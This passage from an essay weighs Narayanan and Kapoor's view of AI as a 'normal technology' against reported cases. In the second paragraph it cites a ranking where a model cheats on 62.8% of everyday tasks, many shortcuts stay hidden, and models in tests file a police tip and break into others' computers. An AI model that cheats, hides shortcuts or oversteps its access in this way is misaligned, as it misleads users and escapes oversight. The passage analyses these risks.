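Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their argument much less on what happens inside the models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to rebuild them around electric motors. They distinguish what a system is capable of from the power people give it. Companies and regulators can limit that power with audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. They also adopt new tools slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of the paper's examples is a program for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, which missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Narayanan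 and Kapoor also argue that an AI that took its instructions too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with a major one.

The Gray Swan ranking supports that last argument, because a customer who learns that a model cheats on 62.8% of everyday tasks can refuse to give it anything important. But the argument holds only if a model's failures on minor jobs are visible, and after Google's mistaken penalty more than a third of the shortcuts were not visible. Slow adoption also protects people mainly from systems that customers have not yet adopted. Anthropic's models submitted the police tip and broke into other people's computers during tests, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to trust them. OpenAI and Anthropic cut internet access only after something had gone wrong, although this is the kind of ordinary precaution that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.
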